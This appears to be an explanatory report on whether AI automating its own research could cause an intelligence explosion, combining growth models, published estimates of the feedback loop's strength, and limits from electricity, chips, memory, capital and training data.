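If the times for successive trips around the loop don't have a finite sum, only finitely many trips fit before any date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A has a ceiling. If the times have a finite sum but the gains don't, infinitely many trips finish by some date, and A passes every finite level before then.

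Solomonoff's speed explosion meets both conditions. The first doubling takes two years, all the doublings together take four, and the gains have no limit. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speeds needn't double each time for the total time to be finite. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the total time is 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, although a million generations would fit into 29 years.

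Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time is a poor guide to how dramatic it is. Two of Ord's examples show this if the first trip takes a year and A starts at 1. In one, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A never becomes infinite, but after 25 months it has 620 digits. In the other, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. A becomes infinite after about 100.6 years, but by the end of year 100 it has grown by only about 500.

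Growth without a delay can also be faster than exponential and still not reach infinity in finite time. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A because they learn from one another, then dA/dt = kA log A. With k = 1 per year and natural logarithms, two researchers would become about 170 after two years and 1.1 million after three.

### An explosion that ends in a plateau

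Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving how companies train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects it to tools, in seconds, but this probably yields only limited gains if the model inside stays the same.

A lower limit on generation time would produce an explosion in several phases. To put numbers on Ord's outline, suppose that each trip around the feedback loop raises capability by 50%. While people do the research, a trip takes 12 months, and capability doubles about every 20 months. As AI takes over more of the work, trips get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. If generation time can't fall below one month, growth becomes exponential again at that limit, with capability doubling every 1.7 months.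 Finally, capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

Capability rises a million-fold in less than three years at one trip a month, compared with 34 years at the original pace. This path is both a sigmoid and an intelligence explosion, as is the logistic curve with a million-fold ceiling.

Ord considers this path plausible but doesn't claim it will happen. For example, the gain per trip could shrink before generation times fall very far. Even a constant tenfold speed-up from AI, which wouldn't change the shape of the curve, could be dangerous.

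### Chain reactions

A nuclear reactor has both saturation and regulation. Instruments measure the neutron level, and control rods absorb more or fewer neutrons to keep that level at its target. In most reactors, rising heat also lowers k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes.

Heat alone can end a burst of growth in a reactor's power. A research reactor in Vienna normally produces up to 250 kilowatts. When its operators shoot a control rod out of the core, the power jumps to about a thousand times that level for roughly 40 milliseconds. The fuel heats up, k falls, and the pulse ends without damage.

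In a 1945 experiment called Dragon, the physicist Otto Frisch ended a burst of fission by removing part of the fuel. His team dropped a slug of enriched uranium through a hollow block of the same fuel. While the slug was inside the block, the neutrons that fission releases immediately were enough to make the reaction grow. *Implicit Collision Multiplicity Adjustment for Efficient Monte Carlo Transport Simulation* (2025) calculates that the power peaked at about a billion times its starting level. After the slug fell out of the block, the power dropped to about a ten-thousandth of its peak. It was still roughly 100,000 times the starting level because delayed neutrons from the burst kept arriving.

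The Hiroshima bomb limited itself too. If each fission causes two more every hundred-millionth of a second, 80 generations take less than a microsecond and split almost a kilogram of uranium. The bomb split roughly that much of its 64 kilograms. By then the energy released had blown the uranium apart, so neutrons escaped more easily, k fell below 1 and the reaction stopped. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) calls the design "terribly inefficient". The bomb still exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT and destroyed most of the city.

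The reaction stopped with more than 98% of the uranium unused. At one doubling per generation, about six more generations would have used it all. A limit can therefore prevent almost all of the possible growth and still take effect too late to prevent an explosion.

Los Alamos staff knew enough about their chain reaction to use this design without a full-scale test, partly because they had run experiments to measure how it would behave. AI companies have no comparable measurements of their feedback loop. Ord suggests governments could start by requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

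## Do diminishing returns to research outweigh the feedback?

Better AI can do more AI research, but research tends to get harder once people have made the easy discoveries. Whether the feedback loop speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation that allows for both effects. He wanted to explain why growth in rich countries had not sped up even though they employed far more scientists than before.

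### The equation for ideas

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and let L be research effort. Jones's equation is

dA/dt = θL^λA^(1−β)

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.8, they make only 1.74 times as much, because some of them unknowingly work on the same ideas. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

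percentage growth rate of A = θL^λ/A^β

If β is zero, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team's yearly percentage improvement halves whenever A doubles.

When people do the research, efficiency A can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if research effort L grows too, fast enough that L^λ grows at the same rate as A^β. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times each time effort doubles. This ratio is r, the returns to software research.

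Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = cA for some constant c. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = θc^λA^(1+λ−β)

This has the form dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. The feedback exponent p is above 1 if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1.

The table shows what this means if λ is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

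| | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 | β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback exponent, p | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Returns to research, r | 1.33 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 13% less | the same | 15% more |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| Time for the eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months | 24 months |

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, a factor of 0.87 in the first column and 1.15 in the last. The first column reaches infinity after 46 months, but Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time also shrinks towards zero.

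The ratio r shows whether doublings get faster or slower, but not by how much. If λ were 0.4 and β were 0.3, r would still be 1.33, but each doubling would take only 7% less time than the last.

### Harder research, faster progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues compared research effort with results across a range of industries. Effort kept rising, while results per researcher fell sharply. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

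Thorstad used the same history to argue against Bostrom's assumption that progress gets easier as machines improve. The argument is good, because the history shows that β is above zero, but an explosion only requires β to be smaller than λ. Chip density doubled about 20 times over this period while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r was about 5. If the number of chip researchers had automatically grown in proportion to chip density, progress in chips would have accelerated. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom's team found much steeper diminishing returns, equivalent to an r of about a third.

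*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise points out that progress can accelerate while each improvement takes more work. This happens if the capacity to do the work grows faster than the amount of work needed. Writing, printing and digital networks have added to that capacity by saving people from repeating what others had already done.

### Estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, research still gets harder, but the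 first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

Eth and Davidson estimate r for real software using analyses by Epoch AI, which compare efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
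| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Programs for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates of r are above 1. Eth and Davidson consider the one for image recognition the most relevant, and its range of 0.8 to 2.4 allows for either a fizzle or an explosion. That range is too narrow, because the number of researchers is a rough measure of research effort and their average ability may have changed. The image recognition figures also measure how much computing power it takes to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers that fit on a set of chips depends on how much each one needs to run. The estimates leave out improvements that give AI new abilities instead of reducing the computing power needed for existing ones. Eth and Davidson think that these improvements matter more, and counting them would raise r.

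A more serious problem is that past researchers had more and more computing power. If some of their progress came from that, these estimates are too high for a world in which only the software improves.

Even an r below 1 could bring rapid progress for a while, because full automation would add a great deal of research labour at once. Eth and Davidson guess that software efficiency, which was doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in under a year, even as progress slowed. With an r of 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

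### Experiments need chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests use computing power. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold but the number of chips stays the same, most researchers may be left waiting for experiments to finish. How much this matters depends on how far careful thinking can reduce the need for experiments, for example by helping researchers choose better ones or learn more from small ones.

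Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a standard formula from economics. With one symbol changed, effective research effort is

F = [γK^((s−1)/s) + (1−γ)L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Here K is computing power for research, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. If s is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. F takes the place of L in Jones's equation.

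The next table shows what happens if labour grows a thousandfold, computing power stays fixed, and the two have equal weights. The last column gives the condition for progress to keep accelerating, assuming λ is 0.8.

| Elasticity, s | Growth in effective research effort | Acceleration requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | β below 0 |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | β below 0 |
| 1 | 32-fold | β below 0.4 |
| 2 | 266-fold | β below 0.8 |

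The condition r > 1 is therefore enough only if s is above 1. If s is below 1, the feedback loop can't sustain itself unless ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated s from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that period, so they measured how much more of it the companies used per employee. This gave an s of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power. But the leading models also grew, so an experiment close to their size needed far more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative s is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An s of zero would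 mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, the staff counts include people who don't do research, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. If the true proportion was constant but not a third, the error would matter little, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly distorted.

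Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps if researchers can learn from experiments of a fixed size, but not if they need experiments as big as the latest models and keep using the gains to build bigger models.

A shortage of computing power could also make the discoveries themselves less useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss findings by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version, with C for capability and T for training compute,

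C = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 1,000, raising A from 10 to 1,000 makes AI a hundred times as capable, but raising it further does nothing. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less pessimistic explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. If companies had to stop scaling up, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement.

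### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham's team estimated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research about 9% more productive, short of the 15% that a self-sustaining loop needs. The 15% comes from a condition that multiplies three numbers:

r × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues calculate r by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The last number is how many points a model gains when training compute, or equivalently algorithmic efficiency, rises by a factor of 2.718. It is about 6.5, so the middle number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise a company's research productivity by more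 than about 15%.

The 9% comes from a survey in which Anthropic staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was unclear and may have been zero. Quadrupling over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Multiplying the three numbers gives a loop strength of 0.56, where 1 is the threshold.

This result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency covers only the first stage of training, and they cite one estimate of a tenfold yearly gain across all stages. That would make r about 2.1 if research effort still tripled.

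| Productivity gain from AI | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold, but none of the four is far-fetched. The calculation also averages over more than a year in which AI's contribution grew, so it probably understates the effect of the latest models. In a METR note on the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill write that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

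### Naam's case for a weak loop

Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimates that the loop's current strength is 0.1 to 0.2, so it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam calls this estimate tentative and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Much of the evidence comes from a report that OpenAI published that month about its own researchers. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas extrapolating from benchmark scores would suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol could do so on tasks of about four hours. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks are different. Researchers may also step in because they have changed their minds, which doesn't happen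 in a benchmark. But an AI that often needs help with tasks that take a person 15 minutes can't yet run a research programme that takes people months.

OpenAI's researchers also got little extra output from using far more AI. Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the company used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the number of experiments is proportional to the number of tokens raised to some power, that power is about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens.

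These numbers are hard to interpret. If the supply of chips limited the number of experiments, for example, the AI may have improved the quality of the experiments instead. Researchers also use tokens for many things besides running experiments. And since people still directed the work, the ratio doesn't show how much fully automated researchers could do.

Naam's second argument concerns λ. Alan Chan and colleagues (2026) assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. In Jones's equation, duplication normally keeps λ at 1 or below. Naam reviews experiments in which many copies of an AI worked on one problem and finds that their ability to solve harder problems often rose only with the logarithm of the number of copies, or more slowly. If returns to the number of AI researchers are logarithmic, the percentage growth rate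 of A is proportional to log(A)/A^β. For any β above zero, this rate eventually falls, so adding copies alone can't sustain an explosion.

One counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours. Naam replies that the size of the team doesn't show how much each additional agent contributed. That is true, but the same uncertainty applies to Naam's experiments, which measured how well teams of a particular model cooperated under a particular setup, and both the model and the setup could improve. AI researchers could also work on thousands of separate questions instead of the same one, and Naam agrees that independent jobs can scale much better.

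The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, because he thinks the two fields are similar enough. In mathematics, AI went from unreliable addition to a Millennium Prize problem in about three years, because computers could check its answers and give it endless practice. Patel adds that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, since AI works about ten times as fast and doesn't need evenings or weekends off. This would be a large one-time gain in labour, but it would not make the feedback loop sustain itself unless later gains also outpaced the growing difficulty of research.

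### Losses along the way

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. Lambert says an explosion requires that AI can keep improving itself, that each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the loop doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. The third condition is stricter than necessary. In Jones's equation, λ below 1 and β above zero both reduce efficiency, but progress still accelerates if λ is greater than β.

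Lambert's description of where the losses occur is more useful. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as how well a model predicts text, but a better score doesn't always make the model more useful. In post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which agents don't do when they optimize a single score.

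Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and that most progress between them comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. In one of the company's regular tests, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

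Anthropic's agents have also run a research project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two people spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while the agents closed 97%. The agents chose their own experiments, but people had picked the problem and the scoring rule. The project supports both sides, because the agents did excellent work towards a clear goal, but some of the benefit was lost when their method was applied to full-size models.

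Anthropic's evidence on judgement is weaker. The company found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic chose moments when researchers had done badly, the test shows that models are improving but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

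### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these tests measure parts of the research process. In November 2026, METR tried to measure the effect on the whole process, using 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute.

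The result depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump. Smith lists the absence of acceleration among Naam's arguments in September. His argument was a reasonable reading of the public data, but METR's findings now count strongly against it, at least for one company.

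Staff reported a much larger effect than the company's results showed. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up a person is different from speeding up a company. If code is ready sooner but the experiment still takes a week, a new model doesn't arrive much earlier.

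There are several reasons to be cautious about the 1.9 figure. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate broader progress. Growth in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Finally, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That reason is plausible, but without the evidence, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

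METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be a major bottleneck over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, as Infobae notes.

### A one-off speed-up or a self-sustaining loop?

A doubling of the pace could come from a self-sustaining loop, but also from either of two weaker effects. The first is a one-off gain. Suppose AI multiplies research effort by four and that multiplier never grows, while other research inputs keep tripling each year. With λ and β both at 0.8, progress immediately becomes three times as fast. But researchers also reach the harder problems sooner, so progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before after one year, and 1.1 times after two. The software stays four times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, a lead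 of about 15 months.

If the feedback loop has a strength G below 1, progress settles at 1/(1 − G) times its old pace, as long as companies keep adding people and chips at the old rate. A strength of 0.5, for example, doubles the pace. If companies stopped adding people and chips, progress would slow down. Only a loop with a strength above 1 would keep progress accelerating without these additions.

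METR's figure gives a rough idea of what G might be. AI improves because companies train it with more computing power and because their algorithms get better. Only algorithmic progress sped up, so it must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. Cunningham and colleagues cite training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, and use a tripling of algorithmic efficiency. At these rates, algorithms would have to be improving about three times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the total acceleration, as METR guesses, a feedback loop that had reached a steady state would need a strength of about 0.6.

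That is close to the 0.56 from Cunningham's team and several times Naam's estimate. But the agreement is weak evidence, because both calculations use some of the same numbers and the loop has probably not had its full effect yet. The true strength could therefore be higher. It could also be lower, if much of the acceleration came from researchers starting to use agents, which they can only do once. OpenAI's figures suggest that this effect could be large. The median researcher there spent almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which is too fast for a share to keep growing for long.

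Anthropic argues that progress will still compound even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because people can spend all their time choosing directions and leave the rest to AI. This division of labor alone gives only a one-off gain. As with Thorstad's bottleneck, if people still have to do 5% of the work at their old speed, research can speed up at most twentyfold. That would still be enormous, and would count as an explosion by some definitions.

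One year of data from one company can't distinguish these possibilities. If the strength of the loop is fixed and below 1, progress should settle at a faster but steady pace over the next few years. If the strength keeps rising, as Cunningham and colleagues think it has been, progress could keep accelerating whether or not the loop has passed the threshold. A more direct test would hold a research group's staff and computing power constant, give it successive generations of AI, and measure whether each new generation speeds up its work by more than the rising difficulty of research slows it down.

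### Loops that include chips

The feedback discussed so far runs only through software. AI can also help engineers design better chips and factories make more of them, and companies can spend AI revenue on computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that these loops could cause an explosion even if the software loop is too weak to do so. More chips would also ease the shortage of computing power for experiments. But these loops are slower, since a new chip factory takes years to build, while new software can be ready in weeks.

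## Which resource and physical limits could stop AI growth, and how far off are they?

Chip factories take years to build, which slows growth but doesn't stop it. Ord distinguishes limits by their effect on the growth curve. A limit on the level of capability flattens the curve into a plateau. A limit on how much capability can rise each year turns it into a straight line. A limit on percentage growth per year turns it into an exponential, however strong the feedback is.

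Suppose a company's computing power starts at 1 and would double every year if nothing limited it. The table applies each limit separately.

| Year | No limit | Level at most 100 | At most 10 added a year | At most 40% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 26 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 76 | 29 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 100 | 126 | 156 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100 | 176 | 837 |

The limit of 40% a year holds the company back most at first, but eventually becomes the least restrictive of its limits. The worst shortage today may therefore have little effect on how far growth can eventually go.

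The effect of a shortage also depends on what else is changing. A company that can't get more electricity can still grow its computing power exponentially as long as chips keep becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts that improvement at roughly 40% a year.

### Electricity

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts the world total at 28,600 TWh, so data centers used 1.7% of it. AI data centers had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand. The chips use about 40% of the power, and much of the rest goes to cooling.

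*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) says that the power needs of data centers have been roughly doubling every year. This can't last long, because the world uses about 3,300 GW on average, and seven doublings from 30 GW would exceed that by the end of 2032.

The IEA expects growth to slow much sooner. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, but the agency projects that it will only triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow by about 25% a year. The IEA wrongly predicted for years that solar power's growth would slow, but its projection for data centers in 2025 was right, and it can cite specific shortages as reasons for a slowdown.

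Gas turbines are one of these. Customers have ordered 110 GW of them, but the world's factories can make only 60 to 70 GW a year, according to National Law Review's *How the Data Center Boom Is Squeezing Oilfield Services Companies*. If AI companies got 65 GW of turbines every year and no other new power, their capacity would rise from 30 GW to 355 GW in five years, compared with 960 GW if it doubled every year. Annual growth would fall from over 200% in the first year to 22% in the fifth.

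Connecting to the grid is also slow. Half of the American power projects that get built take more than five years to go from applying for a connection to operating. The United States adds less than 65 GW of generating capacity a year and needs about 80 GW, according to Mint's *AI data centres, desperate for electricity, are building their own power plants*. China added 429 GW in 2024, so the American shortfall comes from planning and construction rather than a physical limit.

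Companies can get around some of this by paying more. In September 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze*, Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for gas-fired generators with a capacity of up to 1.7 GW, due within two years. That is about $2 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $32 billion per gigawatt for the largest AI data center that Epoch AI lists, which cost $35 billion for 1.1 GW. Ostrovsky thinks American power supply will probably keep up, because a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the electricity. The existing American grid could also supply another 76 GW if data centers partially shut down when other demand peaks, cutting their yearly energy use by 0.25%.

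AI can ease the power limit by making chips and software more efficient, but it can do much less to shorten the wait for turbines or permits.

### Voters and regulators

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten American states chose new limits or requirements for data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Measures in the Midwest most often capped a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. The 1.1 GW data center on Epoch AI's list is 44 times that cap. Other measures are milder, and some last only 180 days. At least six places voted for outright bans, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

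A town's vote mainly affects where companies build data centers. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expect tighter regulation rather than broad bans, and say projects may move to other states. Statewide decisions could matter more. Texas accounts for about a quarter of US data center capacity due by 2030, and candidates who campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia.

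Texas had already paused new grid connections for data centers of 75 megawatts or more in August, while the state audited the applicants. By late November there was no public sign that the pause had ended. More than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect. Together they would need 474 GW, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. Most of these projects may never be built. *Texas Large Loads* (National Law Review) reports that the grid operator put only 66 GW in its top tier and excluded 302 GW from its first study. The pause exempts projects that bring their own power (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*), which gives companies another reason to buy generators.

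Political limits are hard to place on a growth curve because voters can tighten or remove them at any time. They could slow AI well before any physical limit does, but so far American limits have mostly raised costs and caused delays.

### Chips and memory

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth in 2023 was exceptional because companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT came out, so the drop isn't necessarily the falling percentage growth of an S-curve. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

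Memory is currently the tightest constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make from DRAM, the same kind of memory that phones and laptops use. *AI is gobbling up the world's memory chips* (Yang and Chang, 2026) reports that prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 as memory makers switched to AI customers. According to the market research firm IDC, AI orders and long-term contracts now tie up about half of memory makers' capacity (Mediasat, *IDC*, 2026).

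AI companies secured about half of the world's memory capacity partly by outbidding phone makers. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Once AI has taken the other half, its memory use can grow only as fast as supply. IDC expected the supply of DRAM to grow by 16% in 2026, according to @IT's *「安価なメモリ」の時代は終焉へ*. If AI's memory needs doubled every year while supply grew at that rate, AI would need all of the world's memory after about 15 months.

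The shortage also gives memory makers money to expand production, since IDC expects their revenue to grow four- to fivefold in 2026. New factories should open in 2028, and IDC expects no relief before the second half of that year. ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026) reports that some large cloud providers have secured supplies until 2030 or 2031, so the shortage may barely affect the companies with the most money. It would make it much harder for a newcomer to catch up.

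Better software and chip design can do more with the same hardware. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. AI could eventually speed up construction as well. *The industrial explosion*, a forum post, suggests that AI could direct factory workers so well that ordinary workers approach the productivity of the best. Human bodies would soon limit those gains, and further growth would have to come from robots. These changes would relax the limit on yearly supply, but using AI to direct workers depends on regulation and on how quickly people adapt, and companies would have to manufacture the robots in huge numbers.

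Bigger data centers also take longer to build. xAI finished its 300-megawatt Colossus in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical, and Meta's Hyperion, at over 1.5 GW, should take four or five, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If a company waits until each site is running before it starts one ten times as large, its capacity grows tenfold a year when a site takes one year to build, but only 78% a year when a site takes four. The company can avoid the wait by starting the next site early, but it has to commit tens of billions of dollars before it knows whether the last site was worth building. Longer lead times haven't caused a visible slowdown yet. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

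### Capital

The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. If that growth continued, they would invest over $11 trillion in 2031, nearly a tenth of what the world economy produces today. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing even faster, rising fourfold a year to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Three more years at that pace would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year.

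So spending has to slow within several years unless AI makes the economy much larger. It could slow sooner, because the IEA says the investments are now too large for companies to fund themselves. Companies therefore depend on investors, who can change their minds quickly.

Jafari and colleagues model how far reinvested profits can support growth. With the symbols changed, and leaving out the cost of deploying AI, their equation is

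dM/dt = qM^z − wM

Here M is the capital invested, q is how much new investment it generates, w is the fraction that wears out each year, and z says whether returns grow faster or slower than the investment. If z is below 1, capital levels off at

M = (q/w)^(1/(1−z))

For example, if z is 0.8 and q is twice w, capital levels off at 32 units. If better AI raised q by 10%, the plateau would rise by 61%, to about 52 units. AI could therefore raise the limit on capital a great deal by earning more. This is already happening. Ostrovsky reports that revenue at the fastest-growing leading AI company has risen about tenfold a year, faster than Anthropic's spending on computing.

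Forecasts of when these constraints will slow AI differ mainly about the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, found that investment, chips, data and energy could all probably keep growing at their existing rates until 2030. It listed the most credible reasons for an earlier slowdown as a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so an increase as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. The two forecasts are compatible if the slowdown comes late in that window. After the slowdown, computing power would still grow exponentially for a while, but at a lower rate.

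### Training data

Language models learn first from text that people have written, and companies are using it up. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, and estimated that companies would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, so three more doublings would use nearly all of the estimated stock.

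Models can already produce some of their own training data where a computer can check the answers, by generating many problems and keeping the solutions that pass. Companies also buy data and practice environments, and their annual spending on these has risen to billions of dollars within two years.

The dispute is about skills that a computer can't check. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI research itself depends on such skills, including choosing good experiments and running huge computing clusters. Much of the knowledge behind these skills is in people's heads, and some depends on studies no one has done yet. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first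 attempt to use it would fail. Such delays could stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years.

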